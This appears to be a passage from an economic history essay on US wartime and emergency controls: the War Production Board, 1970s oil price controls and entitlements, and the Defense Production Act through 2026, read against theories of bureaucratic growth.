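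Military officers also sat on the Board's committees, where they could delay decisions they disliked. Some of their superiors wanted the armed forces to run the economy outright, but Roosevelt and Congress refused. In late 1942 Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, tried to take charge of production schedules on the Board's behalf, and the services openly resisted. The compromise gave him the authority but required him to issue his directives through the military's supply branches.

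The conflict peaked in February 1943. By one account, Roosevelt was hours from offering Nelson's job to Baruch when Nelson dismissed Eberstadt, who had the Army's support, and told the press. Roosevelt kept Nelson, but in May he created the Office of War Mobilization under former Supreme Court justice James Byrnes to settle disputes between agencies, so the Board could no longer claim final authority over production.

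Congress acted mostly by investigating and by protecting particular groups. A Senate committee under Harry Truman criticized confused lines of authority and supported civilian control. Farm-state members limited the price office's power, as they had with fats and oils.

The law was less of an obstacle than the Roosevelt administration had feared. According to *Administrative War* (Cuéllar 2014), the federal income tax covered less than a tenth of the labor force in 1940, and it was unclear how far an agency could go in demanding a company's records. The administration responded by building agencies that worked through contracts, regulations and taxes rather than taking direct control of industry. Courts increasingly accepted broad grants of power to these agencies, as when the Supreme Court upheld the price control law in *Yakus v. United States* (1944).

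Cuéllar argues that political and legal friction shaped this growth but left plenty of room for it. The Board's conduct is consistent with that. It let firms appeal its orders, gave accused violators hearings, and used its power to seize property only seven times in 1944. A more aggressive agency might have lost in court or in Congress, so restraint may have helped the Board keep its broad powers until the end of the war.

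### The dispute over reconversion

By the spring of 1944 the military was cutting some contracts, and shortages of materials were no longer limiting war production. Nelson wanted to let factories with idle workers and machines start making civilian goods. The armed services objected that workers would leave war plants if they thought the war was almost over. Some large manufacturers that were still making weapons were also unhappy to see smaller competitors return to civilian markets.

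The head of the War Production Board wanted to relax its controls, while the military, which had first claim on supplies, wanted to keep them. In theories of bureaucratic growth, the agency usually defends its controls against people who want to be free of them. Olson's account of organized beneficiaries fits this case better than Niskanen's account of ambitious officials, although the generals were also concerned with winning the war.

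Nelson lost much of the argument. Roosevelt sent him on a mission to China in August, and another official soon took over the Board. The Board still introduced a limited "spot authorization" plan, which allowed civilian production in places with spare capacity. In September the services returned more than 300,000 tons of their steel for the coming quarter, enough to create a reserve for the plan. Then fighting in Europe proved harder than expected, and military orders rose steeply. Manufacturers received permission to use only a very small part of the reserve, and on 7 December the Board froze most nonmilitary production at its current level.

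The services could fairly say that events had proved them right. But the cutbacks earlier in the year had already caused workers to leave, and the Board had meant the civilian work partly to keep those workers together in case orders returned.

### Closing down

After Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Board revoked most of its orders within weeks and ended the Controlled Materials Plan that September. In November, a smaller Civilian Production Administration took over what was left. The library record for the War Production Board's bulletin *Products and Priorities* (1942) lists supplements from the Board in October 1945, from its successor until December 1946, and from an Office of Temporary Controls until the spring of 1947.

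In 1946 the Civilian Production Administration used old powers for a new purpose. Returning veterans needed homes, so it restricted commercial building to save materials for housing. This expansion was fairly short, and Congress voted to approve its aim in the Veterans' Emergency Housing Act that May.

Producers and retailers campaigned against the price office, and its powers lapsed at the end of June 1946. Food prices rose 14% in less than a month, according to Nuremberg Media's *US Congress Reinstates Office of Price Administration* (2021). Some of that rise was probably inflation that the price ceilings had been holding back. Congress restored weaker controls in late July. President Truman removed most of the remaining controls after his party lost the congressional elections in November, and in December he merged both agencies into the Office of Temporary Controls, which closed in 1947.

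Price control thus ended under pressure from organized producers, and the consumers who benefited from it were too scattered to save it. Rent control lasted longer. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* traces it from the Advisory Commission through the price office to the housing agency Congress created in 1946, which ran it for several more years. Tenants were numerous and lived close together, and the housing shortage continued after factories had returned to normal. Sugar rationing also continued into 1947, and Congress kept narrow powers to allocate tin and a few other imported materials.

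Cuéllar finds that the war agencies left a larger legacy in the law. Courts continued to accept broad delegations of power, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 made some of the wartime framework permanent, including limits on how agencies could act. The federal government also kept much of its wartime size and revenue, which it had not done after 1918. It is hard to know how much of this came from the war agencies, because the Cold War began before demobilization was complete and would have required a large government anyway.

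## Petroleum allocation in the United States, 1973–1981

In August 1971, President Richard Nixon froze most American wages and prices to slow inflation. Controls on most goods ended in April 1974, but oil controls lasted until January 1981, and an allocation system involving every refinery in the country grew around them.

This is roughly what Mises would have predicted, and there was no war on American soil or mass mobilization to explain it. But there was an Arab oil embargo and a huge rise in the world price, so one still has to separate what the controls caused from what they responded to. The programs' paperwork helps with this. Robert Plett Associates' *Analytical history of the entitlements program* counts 167 official notices on the structure of that program alone.

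| Entry | Petroleum allocation |
|---|---|
| Original mandate | Allocate and price crude oil and its products during shortages, until 28 February 1975 |
| Widest reach | Payments between refiners; subsidies for small refiners, synthetic fuels and an oil stockpile |
| Authority for growth | Acts of Congress and agency regulations |
| Main mechanism | Two prices for the same good, then claims for special treatment |
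| Ending | Executive order in January 1981; legal authority expired that September |

### Controls before the embargo

The 1971 price freeze held petroleum products at their August prices. In August, gasoline is relatively expensive and heating oil is cheap, so refiners had a reason to make too little heating oil, and parts of the country ran short in the winter of 1972–73. By spring 1973, large oil companies were cutting supplies to independent dealers, who had depended on the companies' surplus. The Senate passed an allocation bill that June, four months before the embargo began.

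In August 1973 the Cost of Living Council, which ran Nixon's price controls, divided domestic crude oil into two classes. Output up to what a property had produced in 1972 was "old" oil, which was subject to a ceiling price. Anything above that was "new" oil, which sold at the market price. This was a fairly sensible way around the problem of Mises's dairy farmers, because a producer who pumped an extra barrel received the full price for it. But refiners now paid two prices for crude, and the gap widened when the world price roughly quadrupled that winter.

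Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act in November 1973. The House approved the final text by 348 votes to 46, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 425*. The act, *Public Law 93-159* (U.S. Congress, 1973), gave the President "specific temporary authority" and 15 days to issue rules allocating crude oil and every major petroleum product. He could exempt a product that was no longer in short supply, but only one product at a time and for up to 90 days, and either chamber of Congress could block the exemption.

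The Act was temporary, but its purposes were broad. Its nine objectives included heating homes, supporting farms, running refineries at full capacity, promoting economic efficiency and interfering with markets as little as possible. Another was to "restore and foster competition" in the oil industry and keep small and independent firms viable. The need to help independent dealers through a shortage ends with the shortage, but the goal of fostering competition has no end date. Much of what officials did later was therefore within the original mandate, even if it looked surprising.

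One clause directed the President to consider giving oil to users whose supply of other fuels had been curtailed by government order. This closely fits the theory of spillover, because federal price ceilings had contributed to a shortage of natural gas, and factories that lost their gas turned to oil.

### Temporary agencies and moving deadlines

Nixon created a Federal Energy Office by executive order in December 1973. That winter, a Senate bill, the *Energy Emergency Act*, proposed an emergency agency that would last until May 1975. In May 1974 Congress instead created the Federal Energy Administration, a temporary agency set to last about two years.

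The Federal Energy Administration's deadline passed in the summer of 1976 before Congress had agreed on a longer extension, and for two weeks President Gerald Ford ran its work through a revived Federal Energy Office. Congress then extended the agency to the end of 1977. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the same law removed a requirement that the President recommend whether to close, continue or reorganize it. The change may have been routine, since the government was already considering a larger reorganization. The new Department of Energy absorbed the agency in October 1977, along with nuclear weapons work and research programs unrelated to oil allocation.

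The controls had their own deadline, which Congress extended in late 1974 by six months, to August 1975. The Federal Energy Administration supported this extension, as Niskanen would expect, but so did the Office of Management and Budget, which had no program to protect. In July 1975 Congress passed a bill to extend the controls again, cap the price of uncontrolled oil and give relief to small refiners. The budget office's memorandum *Enrolled Bill H.R. 4035* (1975) recommended disapproval, and Ford vetoed the bill. The controls lapsed for most of September.

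Ford wanted to phase out the controls, and most Democrats in Congress wanted to keep them. The compromise, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975, made the controls mandatory through May 1979 and let the President continue them until September 1981. An authority that Congress had granted for 15 months could now last almost eight years. The push for an extension came mainly from legislators who thought voters would blame them for expensive gasoline, and less from the agency.

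### Freezing suppliers and sharing crude oil

The first allocation rules required suppliers to keep serving the firms they had served before, usually in proportion to what those firms had bought in 1972. This protected independents that a large company might have dropped, but demand had changed since then.

Suppose two filling stations each sold 100 barrels of gasoline a week in 1972. One is in a growing suburb and now needs 130, while the other, near a holiday resort that few people are driving to, needs 70. If supply falls by 9% and each station gets 91 barrels, the suburban station is 39 barrels short and the resort station has 21 left over.

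The national shortfall was about 9% in February 1974, according to Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026). Economists usually measure the loss from a price ceiling by the worthwhile sales that don't take place. Albrecht et al. estimate that gasoline going to the wrong users caused a second loss one to nine times as large, so the total loss would be at least twice the usual estimate.

In February 1974, the government began a Buy/Sell program for crude oil. Refiners with plenty of crude had to offer some to refiners that were short, so that all could run at the same percentage of capacity. They sold it at their average cost plus 6% and transport. If a company's crude cost $8 a barrel on average and it imported an extra barrel for $12, it might have to sell that barrel for about $8.48 and lose $3.52.

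A congressional staff pamphlet in the Senate Finance Committee's *Incentives for Domestic Refining* (1981) reports that some analysts blamed this rule for aggravating the embargo, because it discouraged American companies from buying oil abroad. In June the government changed the rule so that only fifteen major refiners had to sell, and gave small and independent refiners the right to buy.

### The entitlements program

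The two prices for domestic crude also made refiners' costs unequal. In May 1973 refiners had all paid about the same on average for crude. Under two-tier pricing, the major companies had much lower costs because they had better access to old oil, according to a court summary in *Pasco, Inc. v. Federal Energy Administration*. In July 1974 a group of senators complained that independents had to charge five to ten cents a gallon more for gasoline. They proposed a system of tradable tickets that would guarantee every refiner a similar share of cheap oil (Congressional Record, 1974).

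In November 1974, the Federal Energy Administration began requiring refiners to have a ticket, called an entitlement, for every barrel of old oil they used. Each month the agency issued entitlements roughly in proportion to the total crude each refiner processed. Refiners with more old oil than average had to buy entitlements from refiners with less.

In an illustrative case, old oil costs $5.25 a barrel and new oil $12, and two refiners each process 100 barrels. Half of all the oil is old, so each refiner receives 50 entitlements.

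| | Refiner A | Refiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Old oil used | 80 barrels | 20 barrels |
| New oil used | 20 barrels | 80 barrels |
| Average cost before transfers | $6.60 | $10.65 |
| Entitlements received | 50 | 50 |
| Entitlements traded | Buys 30 | Sells 30 |
| Transfer per barrel processed | Pays $2.025 | Receives $2.025 |
| Average cost after transfers | $8.625 | $8.625 |

An entitlement is worth $6.75 here, the difference between the two prices, because a refiner saves that much by using a barrel of old oil. Refiner A pays $202.50 for the 30 entitlements it lacks, and both refiners end up with the same cost. A refiner might even have to pay for permission to process oil from its own wells, a requirement the Texas Observer (1976) satirized as absurd.

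The program also reduced a refiner's net cost for an additional imported barrel. Suppose these two refiners are part of a large industry with the same mix of oil, and one of them imports another barrel at $12. Processing more crude earns it about half an extra entitlement, worth $3.375, so the barrel costs it $8.625. The country still pays the foreign seller $12. A program for sharing cheap domestic oil had come to subsidize imports while presidents were promising energy independence.

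*The Oil Entitlements Program and Its Effects on the Domestic Refining Industry* (Chapel 1976), a RAND paper, tested whether refiners responded to this incentive. The evidence supported the prediction that refiners would produce more and use more foreign crude, and that imports of refined products would fall. Those imports fell from 3.0 million barrels a day in 1973 to 1.6 million in 1980.

The sequence so far fits Mises's account fairly well, although the government could have stopped it at any point by freeing crude prices and taxing the producers' gains.

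### Small refineries built for the subsidy

Spillover doesn't explain why small refiners received more than an equal share. The government had favored them since 1959, when President Dwight Eisenhower limited oil imports to protect domestic producers. Imported oil was cheaper, so a license to import was worth about a dollar a barrel. The government gave the licenses away, and small refiners got a disproportionate number.

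The entitlements program continued this tradition with the "small refiner bias". Companies with a capacity below 175,000 barrels a day received extra entitlements on a sliding scale, and those with 10,000 or less received the most per barrel. The value of this subsidy could grow without a vote. If a small refiner gets an extra fifth of an entitlement per barrel, the extra is worth $1.35 when the price gap is $6.75 and $4 when the gap is $20. At one point the actual bias exceeded $500 million a year for about 100 companies, an average of about $5 million each. The pamphlet for the Finance Committee describes this as much more than the bias's designers had intended.

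Investors responded to the subsidy by building small refineries. The pamphlet lists 56 refineries completed between 1974 and 1979, 36 of them with capacities of 10,000 barrels a day or less. They were typically simple plants that could distill good-quality crude but made little or no gasoline. Some large companies also sold their small refineries to buyers who qualified for the subsidy.

This is a version of McKie's boundary problem in which firms moved inside the line to collect a benefit instead of outside it to escape a rule. The government responded in the Buy/Sell program that began in October 1977, under which a new refinery could receive allocated crude only if its owner had designed it and irrevocably committed 20% of the financing before 24 August 1977. Another 19 refineries still opened in 1978 and 1979, although some owners had presumably made their commitments before the cut-off.

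Some small refiners had the opposite complaint, because they used a lot of old oil and so had to buy entitlements, sometimes from much larger companies. The Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals (1975) describes a special rule that delayed these purchases to give them time to arrange the money. The agency soon extended the delay and considered individual requests for exceptions, although the program already favored small refiners.

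### Other uses for entitlements

Once entitlements were worth money, the government could use them to support many activities connected with oil. It gave partial entitlements to importers of heavy fuel oil on the East Coast and to producers of shale oil, alcohol for motor fuel and fuel made from municipal garbage. Puerto Rican petrochemical plants that imported naphtha and refiners of heavy Californian crude also qualified. Entitlements also reduced the cost of filling the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stockpile.

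This is layering, and the accounting made it easy. A Treasury grant would have needed an appropriation, but an extra entitlement for a garbage plant slightly reduced everyone else's share and appeared in no budget. Congress authorized some of these uses, so they count as voted growth, but regulators added others themselves.

Other parts of the system shrank in 1976, when the government freed heavy fuel oil and heating oil from most controls. The report *Findings and Views Concerning the Exemption of Motor Gasoline* (1977) set out a plan to free gasoline too, with standby power to restore the controls. The government didn't carry out the plan, and gasoline stayed under control until 1981.

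The Buy/Sell program followed supply quite closely. Its sales fell from slightly more than 1 million barrels a day in early 1974 to under 20,000 in 1978, then rose to as much as 300,000 after the Iranian revolution cut supplies. This pattern fits the idea that shortages cause spillover. The entitlements program had no such reason to shrink, because it depended on the gap between controlled and uncontrolled prices, which could persist however much oil there was.

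### Costs and gains

The Ford administration thought that most of the controls were no longer needed to protect priority users or independent dealers, except perhaps as standby measures. A presidential task force studied how to reform the agency's rules and cut back the controls while the executive branch was still administering them. Its report was published as *Federal Energy Administration Regulation* (MacAvoy, 1977). Paul MacAvoy, who led the work, had served on Ford's Council of Economic Advisers.

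Joseph Kalt, an economist at Harvard, produced the best-known estimates of who gained from the controls. He and the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow set out the main figures in *Why Oil Prices Should Be Decontrolled* (1979), which calculated the annual effects of the controls as they stood in May of that year. Kalt's 1981 book, *The Economics and Politics of Oil Price Regulation*, also examined how senators voted on the controls, and found that both ideology and economic interest helped explain their votes.

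Producers were losing about $17 billion a year on the oil they already pumped. Of this, $13.2 billion went to users of crude through the entitlements subsidy and $3.3 billion to special programs such as the small refiner bias. The remaining $0.5 billion was wasted because refiners bought some foreign oil that cost the country more than the products made from it were worth.

Refiners kept part of the subsidy. Arrow and Kalt assumed that about 55% of it reached consumers, which they considered the highest share the evidence allowed. After adding the special programs, they estimated that consumers gained about $8 billion and refiners about $8.5 billion. Politicians defended the policy as protection for consumers, but it benefited refiners' shareholders at least as much.

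The controls also discouraged domestic production, at a cost of about $2 billion a year. If a ceiling holds the price at $13 a barrel, a producer won't extract oil that costs $15 to produce, and the country imports replacement oil at $19. Adding the $0.5 billion above brings the total to $2.5 billion, before counting up to $500 million in compliance costs for firms and perhaps $200 million for the government. These losses are much smaller than the transfers, so the disagreement over the controls was mostly about who should get the money.

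Oil output in the lower 48 states fell by 2.1 million barrels a day between 1972 and 1979, and crude imports nearly tripled, according to the Energy Information Administration's *The U.S. Petroleum Refining Industry in the 1980's*. The controls explain only part of this. Production had already been falling, and the San Francisco Fed described the controls as aggravating that decline.

### The case for the controls

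Supporters of the controls had a reasonable argument about fairness. An embargo and a cartel had raised the world price. Without controls, the owners of old wells would have received several times as much for oil they were already producing, and drivers and people heating their homes would have paid for it.

Arrow and Kalt compared the efficiency gain from decontrolling oil prices with the fairness cost of transferring income from consumers to producers. They counted a dollar for a typical consumer as worth twice a dollar for a typical oil shareholder, who was richer, and allowed for the taxes that producers would pay. They estimated the fairness cost at $1.4 billion a year and the efficiency gain at $1.9 to $2.6 billion.

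The result depends on the weight. If a shareholder's dollar counts for a quarter of a consumer's, the same steps give a fairness cost of about $2.35 billion and a gain of $1.5 to $2.1 billion, which favors the controls. But Arrow and Kalt pointed out that taxing producers' windfall profits and using the revenue to offset consumers' losses would be better than decontrol alone, even by egalitarian standards. This is the stronger objection to the controls because it doesn't depend on caring less about the poor.

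There was also an economic case for protecting independent dealers and refiners. If the major companies had used their cheap crude to drive out these competitors during a temporary shortage, the competitors might not have come back. Entitlements removed most of this advantage. It is less clear that the price ceilings on gasoline protected anyone, since refiners as a group charged less than the legal maximum in every month from 1974 to early 1978. Competition seems to have held pump prices down more than the ceilings did.

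### Decontrol and what remained

In April 1979, shortly before the controls became optional, President Jimmy Carter announced that he would phase them out by September 1981. Congress added a windfall profit tax in 1980. President Ronald Reagan ended nearly all the remaining controls in January 1981, eight days after taking office.

Neither president needed Congress to repeal the controls, because the 1975 law had made them optional after May 1979. The controls would now end unless someone acted to keep them, as was true of the War Industries Board in 1918. A few programs, including the allocation of diesel fuel for public transport, lasted until 31 March, according to *After the EPAA* (1981). The President's authority under the Act expired on 30 September.

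Beneficiaries asked for more help, as Olson's theory predicts. "Protection for Petroleum Refiners?" (1981), an article in *Regulation*, describes how refiners without their own crude wanted a new program to give them some of the cheaper oil when supplies were tight. Within two months of decontrol, a Senate subcommittee was considering tariffs and tax breaks for the industry. Congress passed a standby allocation bill in 1982, but Reagan vetoed it and the Senate failed to override the veto.

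The number of refineries fell from 324 at the start of 1981 to 258 two years later and 205 by 1990. The Energy Information Administration found that the refineries that closed were typically small, independent and simple, which suggests that many had depended on the subsidy. Demand for oil had also fallen sharply, so some would probably have closed anyway.

The windfall profit tax lasted until 1988. The Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals, which Congress had created in 1971 to hear disputes over Nixon's price controls, was still deciding oil cases in the 1980s and closed in 1993. The 1975 law also restricted crude oil exports until Congress lifted the restriction in 2015. In 2014, officials deciding whether a very light oil called condensate counted as crude used a definition from the old price controls, the Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* reported.

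A much narrower allocation power survives. The U.S. Code section *International oil allocations* lets the President make rules for sharing oil with other parties to an international agreement, but the rules can take effect only during an international supply emergency and after the agreement's sharing system has started.

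## The Defense Production Act, 1950–2026

President Harry Truman signed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, about eleven weeks after North Korea invaded the South, and apart from short lapses it has been in force ever since. Congress wrote a separate statute for oil allocation in 1973 and let it expire in 1981, and most of the agencies in the earlier cases disappeared within a few years. Because the Defense Production Act has lasted much longer, its text and uses can be compared across 76 years.

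The Act drew on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). The Act originally had seven titles, but only Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

These three titles grant different powers. Suppose the Navy needs copper pipe. Under Title I, officials can make a mill fill the Navy's order before anyone else's, which is the only one of these powers that takes pipe away from other customers. Under Title III, they can help pay for a new furnace so that the mill makes more pipe. Under Title VII, they can require the mill to report how much pipe it could make, or let it plan production with its rivals without breaking antitrust law.

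| Entry | National Production Authority | International Materials Conference | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mandate | Priorities and allocation for most industrial goods (September 1950) | Recommend how countries should share scarce raw materials (early 1951) | Seven titles serving national defense, the longest-lasting until mid-1952 |
| Widest reach | Metals, many other materials, limits on construction | Seven committees for metals, sulphur, fibres and newsprint | Energy, disasters, infrastructure and homeland security; share purchases |
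| Authority for growth | Agency orders under the Act | Agreement among governments | Acts of Congress and presidential decisions |
| Main mechanism | Military orders and stockpiling | Shortages after rearmament | Wider definitions, and old powers put to new uses |
| Ending | Abolished October 1953; a smaller office took over | Closed 1953 | Due to expire 11 December 2026 |

### Allocation in the Korean War

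Truman divided the new powers among existing departments. The Interior Department took fuels and electricity, Agriculture took food, and Commerce took most industrial goods and set up the National Production Authority to handle them. The Authority began with a single priority rating for defense orders. It also restricted civilian uses of materials, and in October 1950 it banned most new construction for amusement and recreation.

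A single priority rating stops distinguishing urgent orders when too many carry it, as happened with A-1 in 1941. The National Production Authority brought back the Controlled Materials Plan in July 1951, about ten months after the Authority was founded. In the Second World War, the Plan first went into partial operation more than two years after the Office of Production Management was created.

These controls returned faster in the next emergency, as Higgs's ratchet predicts. But officials also had a tested scheme and people who knew how to run it, so experience alone could explain the speed.

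The government ended the Plan in mid-1953, around the date of the Korean armistice, and abolished the Authority on time that October. A smaller office in the Commerce Department continued the Authority's original task in a narrower form, keeping a priority scheme for military and atomic energy orders. That scheme eventually became the present Defense Priorities and Allocations System.

### The steel seizure of 1952

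Under Title IV, the government imposed general price ceilings in January 1951, and a Wage Stabilization Board reviewed pay. In March 1952 the Board recommended a raise for steelworkers. The steel companies wanted to charge about $12 more a ton in return, but price officials would allow only about $3. Charles Wilson, who had fought the armed services over production schedules in 1942, was now in charge of mobilization. He thought the companies deserved a larger increase and resigned.

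On 8 April 1952, hours before a strike was due to begin, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The seizure closely fits Ludwig von Mises's argument that price controls lead to further government intervention. Because the government controlled the price of steel, a wage dispute became a dispute with the government, which then tried to run the industry.

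Truman relied on the President's own constitutional powers to seize the mills, rather than on the Defense Production Act. Title II of the Act allowed the government to requisition property, but his lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in June that the President's constitutional powers did not extend to seizing the mills. Congress had set procedures for taking property, and Truman had not followed them.

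The union then struck for 53 days. The price ceiling had helped cause the dispute, and the government ended it partly by letting the companies charge $5.20 more a ton in the settlement.

The ruling restrains presidents who act without a statute much more than those who read one broadly, which gives presidents a good reason to find a statute. Later presidents have usually cited a section of the Act when they wanted to do something new with industry.

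### Sharing raw materials among countries

Rearmament and American stockpiling also pushed up world prices for raw materials, and America's allies complained. In early 1951 the United States, Britain and France set up the International Materials Conference in Washington. Producing and consuming countries sat on its seven committees, which estimated the supply of each material and recommended how much each country should use.

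The committees proposed shares of copper, zinc, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and sulphur, among other materials, but never of cotton or wool. Governments did not have to accept these recommendations. As the supply of each material recovered, the committees stopped proposing shares of it, and the Conference closed in 1953.

The theory of spreading shortages predicts this at the end of an emergency, and few of the cases so far show it so clearly. The Conference had no power over prices or mills, and a separate committee handled each group of materials, so each could stop without waiting for the rest. Unlike the Combined Production and Resources Board of the Second World War, the Conference left no comparable successor. Some American manufacturers and senators disliked sharing metals with foreign competitors, which probably made the Conference harder to prolong.

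### Powers that Congress let go

President Dwight Eisenhower began removing wage and price controls in February 1953, and Congress let the authority for them expire at the end of April. The remaining credit controls and the power to requisition property lapsed that summer.

Congress also narrowed Title I in 1953. Since then, the President has been able to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship.

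Under another provision, the Act cannot be read as allowing wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. This limit is one of the four provisions that never expire, so not every permanent provision is a sign of growth.

But price control returned under another law. In August 1970 Congress renewed the Defense Production Act and, in the same bill, passed a separate statute that let the President freeze wages and prices. Nixon used it a year later. Because Title IV had lapsed, Congress had to vote again to authorize controls, but it did so as part of a routine renewal.

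The Act contains fewer powers over production than it did in 1950, but it has gained an important power over foreign investment. A 1988 amendment let the President block foreign takeovers of American firms on national security grounds, and Congress made that power permanent in 1991. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews such deals. The Congressional Research Service treats the committee's work as separate from the rest of the Act, which is reasonable because that work doesn't involve allocating goods.

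### What counts as national defense

The 1950 definition was already fairly loose, because it included any department "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned" with defense. Congress has since added purposes to the definition and widened the powers through provisions outside it. The table includes both kinds of change.

| Date | Change | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Armed forces, Atomic Energy Commission, other agencies concerned with defense, military aid to allies | Korean War |
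| 1953 | Reworded to cover military and atomic energy programs, foreign military aid and stockpiling | End of the Korean War |
| 1970 | Space | Moon landings and military satellites |
| 1975 | A separate clause allows priority orders to increase domestic energy supplies | Oil embargo |
| 1980 | Energy becomes a "strategic and critical material" | Iranian revolution |
| By 1992 | "Atomic energy" in the definition becomes "energy" | Oil shocks and the Gulf War |
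| 1994 | Emergency preparedness | End of the Cold War; civil defense turns to natural disasters |
| 2003 | Protection and restoration of critical infrastructure | Attacks of September 2001 |
| 2009 | Homeland security; aid for other countries' infrastructure | Attacks of 2001 and Hurricane Katrina |

The 1975 clause followed the GAO's recommendation on the priority system. In 1980, after several years of experience with oil entitlements, Congress widened the Act's purpose by calling energy a critical material, but stated that this gave the President no new authority to allocate fuels or fix their prices.

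A new purpose can go largely unused for a long time. Congress added emergency preparedness to the Act's definition of national defense in 1994, but the biggest test of that change came in 2020, when officials needed a legal basis for treating masks as a defense matter. Few of the legislators who voted for the change could have had a pandemic in mind.

None of the additions since 1970 has been removed. Each seems reasonable on its own, and most followed a real emergency. But together they mean that the Act's purpose is no longer its main limit, because a president can connect many industries to energy or infrastructure.

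### Renewals and two lapses

Congress has renewed the Act at least 56 times, or about once every 16 months. Levin counted at least 53 renewals as of June 2025, and Congress has extended the Act three times since. Some renewals lasted five years and others only a few weeks or months.

The Congressional Research Service identifies two lapses of the Act in the past 40 years. The first, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole of the Gulf War. The armed forces still placed priority orders, because the Act's sunset clause did not affect other statutes, including the draft law, that gave the President similar authority.

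The second lapse began on 1 October 2025, when much of the government shut down for lack of funding. The Act expired along with other programs because Congress had failed to pass a budget, not because it had decided that the country could do without the Act. The lapse ended on 12 November, when the President signed the law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law extended the Act only to 30 January 2026.

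Neither lapse therefore shows that the sunset clause works as a review. A later law moved the expiry date from January to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding law signed that September moved it to 11 December.

Stopgap laws also make reform harder. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, praised the September bill for having "no poison pills" and "no divisive wish lists", The Trucker reported. A rule against controversial additions helps prevent a shutdown, but it also excludes amendments to the laws being extended. The same bill renewed a fee under the toxic chemicals law. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) describes how Congress postponed changes to that law as the midterm elections approached.

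The December deadline may lead to another temporary extension. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists this as one of the likely outcomes and notes that government funding, surface transportation, parts of the Farm Bill and several health programs all face action at about the same time.

### Which powers presidents have used

Most uses of the Act are routine. Before the pandemic the Pentagon placed roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all for military goods. The cases in the table attracted attention because they were unusual, so they make everyday practice look more changed than it is.

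| Use | Title | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic supplies, 2020–21 | I, III and VII | Ranked orders, held back exports, paid for new capacity, coordinated distributors |
| Infant formula, 2022 | I | Moved formula makers ahead of other buyers of ingredients |
| Clean energy, 2022 | III | Offered money to manufacturers |
| Large AI training runs, 2023 | VII | Required developers to report |
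| Rare earth mining, 2025 | III | Bought shares in a company |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Probably I | Threatened to use the Act but did not |
| Munitions, June 2026 | VII | Let competing firms plan together |
| Energy, April and October 2026 | III | Authorized purchases and financial support |

The government put one buyer ahead of another only in the first two of these. Most of the recent growth has been in collecting information and in subsidies, which are meant to end a shortage by increasing supply.

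### Pandemic supplies and infant formula

In March 2020 President Donald Trump used Title I to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators. The government later ranked vaccine contracts ahead of other orders for the same supplies. It also used Title III to pay manufacturers to expand, and Congress provided $10 billion for Title III in 2021.

In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency went beyond ranking orders and began holding back exports of respirators, surgical masks and gloves while it decided whether the country needed them. The rule was due to last four months, but the agency extended it twice, to June 2021, and added syringes and needles as vaccination began. This is a small example of growth in both the goods covered and the duration. Vaccines need syringes, so the addition fits the theory of spreading shortages, although the vaccination campaign, rather than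 the mask rule, caused the new demand.

The agency had not sought the work, which makes it closer to Wilson's reluctant agencies than to Niskanen's ambitious ones. Members of Congress complained that the administration was using the Act too slowly, and some doubted that the agency could coordinate its use across the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency acknowledged it might not have had enough trained staff.

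Infant formula ran short in 2022 after Abbott recalled products and closed a large factory in Michigan. In May, President Joe Biden used Title I to give formula makers priority for ingredients and other supplies. A sugar refiner, for example, could have to fill a formula maker's order before a soft drink company's. The orders were narrow and ended with the shortage, but their purpose is harder to connect with national defense.

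In January 2001 President Bill Clinton ordered natural gas suppliers to keep selling to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. President George W. Bush extended the order for about two weeks and then let it lapse.

### Energy, rare earths and munitions

In June 2022 Biden invoked Title III for solar panel components, heat pumps, insulation, electrolyzers and grid equipment. The Trump administration used the same title in April 2026 for coal, petroleum, natural gas, the electric grid and other large energy projects. Both presidents relied on the word "energy" to support largely different industries.

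Trump issued another petroleum determination on 22 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, it came less than two weeks before the midterm elections, after the war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices. The administration had already said it would help expand a Texas refinery. The determination lets the Secretary of War make purchases and provide financial support, and waives some of Title III's requirements, as Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. Unlike the oil allocation of the 1970s, it does not require refiners to supply particular customers.

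Title III normally requires an act of Congress when projects to fix one industrial shortfall cost more than $50 million in total. The President can waive this requirement in a national emergency, or if he decides that a shortfall would severely harm national defense. Biden waived it in February 2023, and Trump waived it for each of the five energy programs in April 2026. Presidents now use the waiver so often that the requirement does little to limit them.

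The Pentagon also used the Act to provide a new kind of support in July 2025, when it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, an American rare earth mining company. The deal put the Pentagon on course to become the company's largest shareholder. It relied on a section of the Act that allows purchases, subsidies and similar incentives but does not explicitly mention buying shares. This is an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

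The administration's use of the Act for munitions was very close to the law's original purpose. It relied on a Title VII power that dates to 1950. In June 2026, a presidential memo started the process for voluntary agreements among defense firms. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that these agreements let firms cooperate in ways that might otherwise be anticompetitive, and that the plan had taken nine months to prepare. The war with Iran had used up large stocks of missiles. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cites one April estimate that the United States might have spent more than half its inventory of four important munitions.

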